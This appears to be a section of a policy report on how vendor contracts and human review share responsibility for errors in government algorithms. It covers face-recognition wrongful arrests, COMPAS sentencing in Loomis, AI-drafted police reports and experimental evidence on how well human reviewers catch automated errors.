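Amazon still lets the customer set the similarity threshold. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends 99% where accuracy matters, but says that even 99% similarity "does not guarantee" a correct match. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* advises customers to test the software on their own images for each use. This advice is reasonable because Amazon doesn't control its customers' cameras, but many of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied had nobody who could run such a test.

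Amazon's cloud division, AWS, makes human review a condition of use. Under its service terms, if police use a face match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties, an "appropriately trained person" must make the decision after an "independent examination of the identification evidence". The agency must also train its staff and publicly disclose how it uses face recognition. An agency that skips the examination breaks its contract and could lose the service. But the person it arrests is not a party to that contract and usually can't enforce it, and Amazon has no obvious way to know how carefully a detective examined the evidence. The police clauses don't set a minimum score, so the 99% score is only a recommendation.

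Amazon can restrict how police use its products as well as make recommendations. In 2020 it barred police from using Rekognition's face-matching feature (*We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*), and the ban was still in its service terms in May 2026. The ban covers police departments' criminal investigations but not searches for missing people, and Amazon denied that the FBI's use of Rekognition broke it, according to the trade magazine Computer Weekly. If Amazon can bar a whole class of customers from a feature, it could also set a minimum threshold for them.

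### "Investigative lead only"

Face-recognition results often come with a notice that they are investigative leads, not grounds for arrest. The notice reflects US law, which requires police to have probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime. The notice also lets whoever supplied the result show later that they warned the police.

State police used face recognition software to search for a man who had stolen watches from a shop, and it returned an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. The report they gave Detroit police had a warning at the top, in bold capitals, that the result was a lead and not probable cause, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. Detectives then put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. They arrested Williams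 in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about thirty hours.

A later case in Florida shows how a warning can get lost between agencies. The main account, ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), presents the side of the arrested man, Robert Dillon. In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage as it played on a screen, and the lead investigator sent pictures of the suspect to neighbouring forces. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search in FACES, a database that the Pinellas County sheriff's office operates for police across the state. The investigator recorded the sergeant's answer as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

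The Jacksonville Beach police had a written rule that described FACES results as "strictly investigative leads" and required the department to make its "own identity determination" before acting on one. But it didn't explain how to make that determination. Dillon also alleges that the sergeant's email had no warning and didn't mention how many other people the search had returned or how they had scored.

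A 93% score measures how similar the software finds two faces, not the chance that they belong to the same person. Suppose that only one stranger in a million would score 93% or more against a particular photo. FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so a search would still return nearly forty strangers. If the real suspect isn't in the database, every face the search returns is wrong. Vendors can encourage people to read the score as a probability. AWS, for example, describes Rekognition's similarity score as a measure of "how likely" two faces are to belong to the same person.

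The investigator called Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a distinctive scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. The restaurant's manager, who had described the suspect as a regular customer, then picked Dillon from six photos and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Nobody showed the photos to the girl.

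Dillon's lawyers argue, soundly, that the manager's choice did not independently confirm the software's match. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the man on the video, and the other five faces were chosen because they resembled Dillon, so he was likely to be the closest to the man she remembered. A lineup built around a face-recognition match therefore partly tests the same resemblance twice. According to the complaint, more than half of the 15 publicly known wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches in the US involved a witness who picked the wrong person from such a lineup.

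In July 2024 the investigator applied for an arrest warrant. He cited the 93% match and the manager's choice but left out Dillon's denial, the licence-plate results and the fact that the suspect was a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Police arrested Dillon at home on August 26 and released him the next day after he borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to make bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months after the arrest.

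Almost everyone involved could say that someone else was responsible. The training materials for FACES leave it to the user to decide whether two faces match. In body-camera footage included in News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026), the arresting deputy told Dillon that "it's all Jacksonville". The Jacksonville Beach police later said that whether to go ahead with a warrant was "solely" the prosecutors' decision. The sheriff of Jacksonville, whose sergeant had supplied the 93%, said that if anyone offered a face-recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office.

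In June 2026 Dillon sued the city of Jacksonville Beach, the investigator, the sergeant and the sheriffs of Jacksonville and Pinellas County, but not the company that made the matching software. The suit seeks damages and policy changes and was pending in July, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. The complaint alleges that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office made another, similar mistake before Dillon sued. In March 2026 police arrested Jalil Richardson, a man from North Carolina, after an "85% match" and a photo lineup, and he spent nearly three months in jail.

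Williams also sued only public defendants: the detective, the city and its police chief. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes the June 2024 settlement, which requires Detroit's police to have independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before making an arrest. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get a warrant. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) also reported the settlement, which gave officers a rule they could follow, unlike a reminder that a match is only a lead.

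City leaders had blamed the investigators, not the software. ClickOnDetroit's *Shoddy investigative work* (2020) reported that the police chief apologised and said he was considering disciplinary action, but kept the technology. In WDET's *Duggan Defends Facial Recognition Tech After Detroit Police Misidentify Black Man*, the mayor compared the case to detectives mishandling DNA, which nobody would treat as a reason to stop using DNA. The comparison is partly fair, since the detectives ignored a clear warning. But a laboratory reporting a DNA match normally also reports how rare the profile is, and a face-search score includes no equivalent information.

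The fifteen known cases are few compared with the more than 8,000 searches a month that FACES alone handles. But these cases become known only when someone discovers that software played a part. Dillon alleges that the Pinellas sheriff's office doesn't track what happens after a search, so nobody can calculate how often searches lead police to the wrong person.

### Caps and indemnities

A liability cap limits how much a customer can recover from a vendor, even if the vendor is at fault. Amazon's standard customer agreement generally caps its liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. North Port is due to pay Clearview $11,400 in the first year and $28,500 in the second. A similar cap on that contract would limit the city to $11,400 for a claim in the first year, compared with the $300,000 Detroit paid Williams.

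The cap binds only the parties to the contract, so someone whom police wrongly arrest can still try to sue the vendor, though they may face other obstacles. But the cap can leave the agency paying for harm that the software helped to cause.

An indemnity can shift that cost back to the vendor, but only for the claims it covers. Amazon promises to defend customers of certain AI services if somebody claims that the output infringes intellectual property, and it applies no damages cap to that promise. The promise doesn't cover Rekognition or extend to wrongful arrests. A vendor could justify the difference by saying that it controls how it builds a text generator but not whom the police arrest. Still, a department whose vendor offers an indemnity should ask which claims it covers.

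Technology companies often ask the customer for an indemnity too, which is a promise to cover the company's losses if a third party sues over the customer's use of the product. Many public bodies can't legally make such an open-ended promise, so they have to strike or rewrite the clause. Some now demand an indemnity from the vendor instead.

### A judge's discretion in *State v. Loomis*

Courts have also treated human discretion as a safeguard. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. His pre-sentence report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a program that Northpointe sold to predict whether offenders would commit new crimes. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

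Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how COMPAS had weighed his answers. The program also took account of his sex and predicted behaviour from data about groups, although a defendant has a right to an individual sentence.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of these arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, even if he couldn't check the calculation. The sentencing judge also had other reasons for the sentence, and had said later that it would have been the same without COMPAS. The court did not think that using a score took away a defendant's right to an individual sentence, because judges had discretion to disagree with it.

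The court set limits, however. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision. Any pre-sentence report that includes them must give five warnings:

- Northpointe has kept its method secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
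- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions by prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

These are better warnings than "investigative lead only", because a judge can learn from them why a score might be wrong. But a judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" still doesn't know how wrong a high score might be, or whether to discount it slightly or ignore it. The *Harvard Law Review* similarly argued in 2017 that the warnings were unlikely to make judges suitably sceptical. One member of the Wisconsin court, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

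The ruling is difficult to follow because a judge has to read a score without letting it affect the length of the sentence, and then explain on the record what role it played. An appeals court can review the explanation but not the judge's thinking. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling remained the law in Wisconsin but did not become a national rule.

### Signing a report that software drafted

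Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, launched Draft One in 2024. The program converts the audio from an officer's body camera into text, and a language model turns the text into a draft police report with gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer then edits the draft and signs it.

Under Axon's default wording, the officer acknowledges using Draft One, confirms having reviewed the text and declares that they are willing to "testify to the accuracy of this report". The signature legally makes the report the officer's own statement, and the officer could lose a case or a career if it is false. But the officer signs with a click, which doesn't show whether they reviewed the text or how long the review took.

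The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police in 2024 that it would not accept reports written with AI tools for the time being. It had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who missed a mistake like that would have certified the report as true.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so a defence lawyer could not compare what the software had written with what the officer had signed. If there was a dispute in court over who had introduced a phrase, the court would have only the officer's memory to rely on. An Axon product manager had said that the company designed it this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for customers. Deleting drafts reduces paperwork for police and prosecutors, but it also destroys the best evidence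 of whether the officer's review made any difference.

Some states now regulate police reports written with AI. A 2025 Utah law requires police to disclose that a report contains AI-generated text and to certify that its author checked it. The law relies mainly on that certification. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a disclosure on every page and the officer's signature confirming that the facts are true. The department must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, so someone else can check how well the officer reviewed it.

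### How far the vendors' argument holds

Vendors have a serious case for leaving decisions to officials. In GovLoop's *Why Human-in-the-Loop Is the Architecture for Government AI*, Chris Radich argues that government decisions rest on law and public trust. Radich, who has worked for several software companies and advised the White House's chief information officer, writes that "someone has to own the decision" and be able to explain and defend it. Few people would want Clearview to decide whom the police arrest. A public official has legal authority that a company lacks, and citizens can challenge the official's decision in court or at an election.

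Officials also know things that the vendor can't. The most useful facts in Dillon's case were where he lived, where his vehicles had been and how often the suspect visited the restaurant. By Dillon's account, the investigator had all these facts and disregarded them. No improvement to the software would have prevented that, and a vendor that accepted liability for every such arrest would be taking responsibility for police work it could not supervise.

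The argument is weaker when vendors exaggerate how much a person can check. Tor Ekeland Law, writing for Clearview, said that the investigator determines who is in a photo and that matches are "easily checked for accuracy with the naked eye". That is sometimes true, and Williams was plainly not the man in the video. But the software selects faces because they look alike, so its most convincing mistakes are the hardest to catch by eye. Dillon's lawyers cite an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated tasks of this kind.

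Vendors also present human review as protection for the agency. Zaizi, a company that builds digital services for the British government, writes in *What’s ‘human in the loop’ and why does it matter* that well-designed human oversight will "insulate your department from risk". It also warns departments that they can't outsource accountability, and recommends showing reviewers the information behind an output, letting them reject it and testing whether they trust the system too readily. Oversight built that way could protect a department by preventing errors. If reviewers get only an approval button, their oversight may still protect the department, but only by giving it an employee to blame.

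Whether the operator really controls a decision depends on what that person can see and change.

| Who decides | What they could check | What they could not see | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator in Dillon's case, as alleged | His address, denial, scar and vehicle records | The other candidates and their scores | Whether to seek a warrant |
| Judge in *Loomis* | His criminal record and the facts of the case | How COMPAS weighed his answers | The sentence |
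| Officer using Draft One | The recording and the officer's own memory | Why the model chose its wording | Every word of the report |

The vendors' argument is strongest for Draft One. The officer was at the scene and can replay the recording and rewrite any part of the draft, so it is fair to hold the officer responsible for the signed report. The argument is weaker for COMPAS, because a judge could overrule the score but had no good way to tell when to do so. In Dillon's case, the investigator had enough information to doubt the match and should answer for ignoring that information, but he had no say in how the search worked or how the sergeant reported it.

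The argument that "the agency sets the threshold" has a similar weakness, because the agency and the operator are different people, though the contract treats them as a single customer. An administrator may choose the setting once or leave the default, and a detective who receives a name by email a year later may not know the setting exists.

Officials can be responsible for an arrest while the vendor remains responsible for how its product presents a match. The vendor chooses the default threshold and decides whether to display a percentage that looks like a probability. It could make the software reject photos too poor to search, or attach the other candidates' scores to every result an officer forwards. Dillon's complaint faults the Pinellas sheriff's office for not requiring safeguards like these, and an investigator in another department could not have added them.

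## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

A contract that leaves the decision to an official protects the public only if the official can tell a correct output from a wrong one. Many governments assume that officials can. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents from around the world that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms, and compared the role they give people with research on how people use such tools. Twenty-three are laws or proposed laws, eight are official guidance, and ten concern US risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare.

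### What the 41 policies ask for

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known, the EU's data-protection law (GDPR), gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Green considers this kind of rule the weakest. Read literally, it no longer applies once an employee clicks "approve", and it doesn't cover the most disputed uses, such as sentencing, because a person already makes the final decision.

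Fourteen documents stress that officials can disagree with the system's output. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, and the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* similarly relied on judges' discretion. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None of them defines the term precisely, but Green found three common elements: the reviewer can override the output, understands how the system works and weighs all the relevant information.

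Green concluded that people can't reliably do what these rules require, and that the rules themselves cause harm. They make faulty tools look safe enough to use, and they shift blame from the vendors and agency leaders who chose a tool to the front-line staff who didn't choose it. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" for a human to review.

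An agency head who buys a bad product is to blame for that mistake whether or not a caseworker later catches the product's errors. But whether the rules give false comfort depends on how many errors reviewers catch, and the evidence on that is more mixed than Green's summary suggests.

### Experiments with risk scores and predictions

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online and gave each of them short profiles of 25 criminal defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or miss a court date. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score from an algorithm that the researchers had built to resemble those in US courts. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew the outcomes, and they paid participants a bonus for accuracy.

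People without the score wrongly predicted trouble for 17.7% of the defendants who caused none, compared with 14.8% for people who saw it. The score alone had a false positive rate of 10.1%, so participants who saw it would have made fewer of these errors by copying it. Fewer than a quarter of them outperformed the score over their 25 cases. Their opinions of its accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on those cases, and the more confident people were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

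The participants also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When it was higher than people would have guessed unaided, it moved their estimates 25.9% more for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score did in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen's analysis suggests that they did so because of facts such as earlier arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The algorithm had already counted those facts, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

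The participants were members of the public, not judges, and the profiles they read contained only the five facts that the algorithm used, plus the defendant's race and sex. They therefore had almost no information beyond what the algorithm used, while a judge may have heard from the defendant's lawyer or read a letter from an employer.

Judges in real cases also depart from the scores. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. The tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants. Green and Chen cite an analysis that found the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back down. That doesn't prove the judges wrong, because the tool's recommendation may itself be wrong. But Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to detain people, and that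 they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

Other experiments suggest that people follow advice selectively. In one pair of studies, researchers gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted the other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. But in the second study, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made it.

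Those studies tested whether people defer more to machines than to human experts. An agency is concerned with whether its staff will miss a wrong output. A caseworker who would accept a colleague's mistake will also accept the same mistake from a program they trust equally.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of predictive policing software trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. An experienced officer may therefore reject a bad recommendation, but if the officer and the software share a prejudice, the officer's agreement adds no protection.

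### Allegheny County's faulty scores

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a technical fault in a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county's hotline began using the program to score reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. A call worker decides whether the county should investigate. If the program puts the risk that a child will be removed from home at 18 or more, it labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it. The county later discovered that a glitch had given the program wrong data, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low.

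*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen in 11,802 of these referrals. Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and in about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their judgement, as the county went on to provide services in more than half of the underscored cases it investigated, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

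Workers were not as good at stopping false alarms. They ordered an investigation in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and in 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed a visit anyway, since a case that should have scored 17 still carries risk.

Another limit of the study is that its "correct" score is what the program would have calculated from the right data, which may differ from the real danger to the child. So the results show that workers can catch a data fault, but they are weaker evidence of whether workers can catch the model's own mistakes.

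De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had the caller's account. They could also look up the family's records, which were still correct, and had time to do so. They had learned the job before the program existed, and the researchers were unsure whether people hired later, who had never worked without a score, would do as well.

### What the pooled results say

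*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

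People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). A vendor can honestly cite the first result and a critic the second. Which result matters to an agency depends on its options. If the law requires an official to decide, the agency can only choose whether to give that official the software, so the first result is the relevant one.

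The averages combine two opposite results. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the same kind of system was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

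In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement most vendors' contracts describe. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference to how well they and the AI performed together.

Some of this evidence is old. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis that automatically adds new experiments as they appear, partly because results from earlier AI may not hold for newer systems. The average loss of 0.23 is therefore a poor guide to what an agency would get from a product it bought today. The split by relative skill is more useful because an agency can test whether its own staff or its software is better.

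Newer research also suggests that training may help more than Green's account implies. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to check the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public in an experiment on advice from AI and human analysts. In every condition, the public changed their answers more often than the cadets did. The paper suggests that the cadets' training may have made them better at judging when to rely on AI, but it did not test that explanation, and people who get into West Point differ from the public in many other ways.

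Few researchers have watched officials at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most writing on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The Allegheny study is valuable because its subjects were making real decisions about families, but it covers only one office and one fault.

### Gun alerts after a human check

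If the thing a system looks for is rare enough, most of the alerts that even a very good reviewer confirms will be false. In the earlier example of a school gun detector, ten of a million camera observations contained a gun, and the software raised an average of 9.5 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose a reviewer checks every alert, dismisses 98% of the false ones and confirms 95% of the correct ones.

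| Stage | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Guns missed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| After one reviewer | 9.0 | 20 | 31% | 1.0 |
| After a second, equally good and fully independent reviewer | 8.6 | 0.4 | 96% | 1.4 |

The reviewer stops 980 false alerts, any of which could have brought armed police to a school, so a school that used the software without a reviewer would be reckless. But the reviewer also confirms about 20 false alerts along with 9 correct ones, so about two in three confirmed alerts are wrong. An officer who hears that someone has "verified" a gun will probably assume much better odds than that. For half of the confirmed alerts to be correct, the reviewer would have to dismiss about 99.1% of all false alerts.

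Two reviewers who see the same image are unlikely to make their mistakes independently. The images that fooled the first reviewer are the ones that look most like guns, and the second may know that a colleague has already confirmed them. A second reviewer would nearly solve the problem, as in the table's last row, if that person had different evidence, such as a view from another camera or a call to a teacher in the corridor, to make their mistakes independent.

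The reviewer also sometimes dismisses a real gun, which raises the share of guns missed from one in twenty with the software alone to about one in ten with both. A vendor that advertises the software's sensitivity together with "human verification" should therefore give the sensitivity of the two combined.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The 98% in that example assumes an alert, well-informed reviewer. Several separate problems can lower the figure, and fixing one may not fix the others.

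Automation bias takes two forms. A person may act on a wrong output despite evidence against it, or may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. London police using live face recognition made the first kind of error. In a study Green cites, officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the bias in several kinds of AI-assisted decision, including medical diagnosis. The report says the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and an agency can change at least the last two.

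Attention can also fade in reviewers who start out sceptical, because after approving many correct outputs they come to see checking as a waste of time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on systems that give people direct answers instead of helping them think a question through. People relied on these systems more over time, and when the systems later gave wrong guidance, users had become worse at noticing even obvious errors.

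Reviewers of a gun detector's alerts learn instead to distrust them, because nearly all are false. Psychologists call people's tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes "algorithm aversion", and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that repeated errors of the same kind reduce reliance on a tool. A school's reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of alerts for umbrellas and phones may dismiss one for a real gun too.

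Some reviewers are attentive but lack the information they need to catch errors. The judge in *Loomis* could not see how COMPAS had weighed the answers, and the investigator in Robert Dillon's case received one name and one score without the other candidates. Reviewers also can't correct outputs they never receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends on which outputs an agency sends for review as well as on finding competent reviewers. If software sends a caseworker only the outputs with low confidence scores, the caseworker will never see mistakes that received high scores.

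One of these constraints is time. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of the 1,009 gun alerts needs more than eight hours to get through them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. Spatola adds that productivity targets can make it sensible for employees to accept that advice quickly.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the reporters that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They knew that the program was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. At that pace, one officer could approve strikes on 180 people in an hour. About 18 of them would have been marked in error, and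 checking their sex would catch few of those errors.

The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. That answer mostly covers what the rules required, not how the officers said they worked. The requirement to examine each target independently has little effect if the reviewer has only 20 seconds to do it.

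Penalties for overriding the system can discourage even a reviewer who has found an error. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to decline a high-scoring case but not to investigate a low-scoring one. This is defensible because a missed case of abuse can be fatal, and workers still declined a third of the cases labelled mandatory. But workers would have reason to follow high scores even without a formal rule. Few people will question an investigation of a family that turns out to be fine, but if a child is hurt after a worker overrides a high score, the program's warning will be on file.

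Accountability can also make reviewers more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. The effect probably depends on whether reviewers must justify every decision or only the ones in which they disagree with the machine.

### When review works

Allegheny's workers did well because they had other information to compare the score with. In *Disparate Interactions*, people had only the facts the algorithm had already used, and they did worse than the algorithm. An agency that wants useful review should therefore find out what information its reviewers will have that the software doesn't use. If they will have none, their review will probably add little beyond formal approval.

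What reviewers can do with their doubts also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* distinguishes three arrangements, using a route planner as an example. In "trivial monitoring", the planner proposes one route and the driver can only accept or refuse it. With an "endpoint action", the driver picks from several routes. In an "involved interaction", the planner and the driver exchange questions and answers before settling on a plan, which might be to take the train. The paper favours the third arrangement for safety because it gives a person more chances to notice a problem, but the results are harder to predict.

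A school employee who can only cancel a gun alert or let it through is in the first position. An employee who can also rewind the video, switch to another camera and ask a teacher what the student is holding is much closer to the third. These extra checks take time, which is a serious drawback if the gun is real.

Another option is to ask reviewers for a preliminary judgement before they see the system's output. Green lists this among the more promising ideas, and it counters the tendency to start from the machine's answer. Because it takes extra effort, it suits a child-welfare office better than a monitoring centre with a thousand alerts to clear.

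Explanations have a weaker record. Several official guidance documents recommend them as a way to make oversight meaningful, but explanations had no detectable effect in the Dutch police experiment or the meta-analysis, and Green cites studies in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Spatola reports a Stanford finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to check. Those conditions probably hold for a highlighted box around the supposed gun, but not for a list of forty weighted factors behind a fraud score.

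Even good review can change a decision in ways the agency did not intend. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) point out that many public decisions balance risk against other aims, so a more accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a better decision. For example, judges deciding on release before trial must weigh the risk of a new offence against the defendant's liberty. Green reports that in simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk when they saw a risk score, and that people can make this shift without realising it.

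Agencies also need a way to measure how well people review a system's outputs. Some official guidance warns that if people nearly always agree with an algorithm, the decision should count as fully automated. This discourages rubber-stamping, but the number of overrides is a poor measure of whether they are correct. If a system makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs and its reviewer overrides 100 of the outputs, at least 90 of the overrides are mistakes. Green adds that an agency that trusts a tool so little that it wants staff to override it often should improve the tool or stop using it.

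A better measure is the share of known errors that reviewers catch. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. An agency could add wrong outputs to a reviewer's queue, either in a training exercise or with safeguards that stop anyone from acting on them. The agency could also see whether its reviewers come close to the 98% in the gun example. Green would go further and require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to publish evidence that their form of oversight works.

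### When the software is better than its reviewer

Agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. Green takes this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one, and the results for fake hotel reviews show that decisions can get worse when the less accurate party makes the final call. As systems improve, the software will probably be more accurate than its reviewers in more public decisions, as it was with the hotel reviews.

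Armed forces already keep people out of some decisions. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 fighter jets taking off from US aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck. Under the flight manual, pilots should try to "remain out of the loop" but watch closely, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. Kahn argues that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that militaries are well placed to find a better safeguard because they can test equipment thoroughly and control how they train its users.

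Jet launches are an imperfect comparison for targeting or policing. Engineers can measure whether a jet cleared the deck and can learn from thousands of launches. Nobody gets such quick and certain feedback on whether a man marked as a target was a militant, or whether a claimant whose benefits were suspended was honest. An agency may therefore believe, without good evidence, that its software outperforms its staff.

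A reviewer is also worth keeping even when the software is better on average, because a person with independent information can catch gross failures while leaving ordinary predictions alone. Allegheny's program may well have predicted some outcomes better than the call workers could, but it could not detect that its data was wrong. The workers did not need to be better forecasters to notice that a low score made no sense for a family with a long and alarming history. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest dividing a task in advance so that the AI does only the parts at which it is clearly better. Only three experiments in their collection had tried this, and the small average gain was not statistically significant.

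All of these arrangements need staff, and some agencies no longer have enough. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". But Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection supported human involvement at the same event.

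Rojas was talking about AI agents in IT and network security, not about decisions on people's benefits. He would let the agents work without a person only if the agency had analysed its networks, kept the agents' privileges to a minimum and monitored them continuously. In network security, these limits may protect the agency better than an overworked employee who approves everything. They are harder to apply to fraud software, because agencies often buy it to stop people's payments, which is the action they would need to restrict.

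## Who is held responsible after an error: the Omnilert cases

When software makes a mistake and nobody stops it, the person whose job was to check it is usually easier to blame than the company that made it. Madeleine Elish described this pattern in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its operator can take the moral and legal blame for something they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology rather than the person. This can happen without anyone intending it.

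### A crash over the Atlantic

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, so the autopilot disconnected and left two co-pilots in control while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never regained control of the plane. All 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

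The co-pilot made a mistake, and much of the coverage focused on it. Elish draws attention to the position automation had put the pilots in. Because the autopilot did nearly all the flying in ordinary conditions, they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they suddenly had to do it with unreliable instruments. French investigators also found that the stall warning went silent when the measured speed was very low and came back when the nose dropped. A pilot who trusted the warning would therefore have thought that lowering the nose, which was the correct action, was making things worse.

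A "moral crumple zone" is someone who gets more blame than their control over the outcome justifies, and the term is easy to apply too widely. The investigator in Robert Dillon's case allegedly had evidence that should have stopped the arrest and left it out of his warrant application, so applying the term to him would excuse too much. Using it fairly requires knowing what the person knew at the time and who designed the conditions they worked in.

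### How people divide blame

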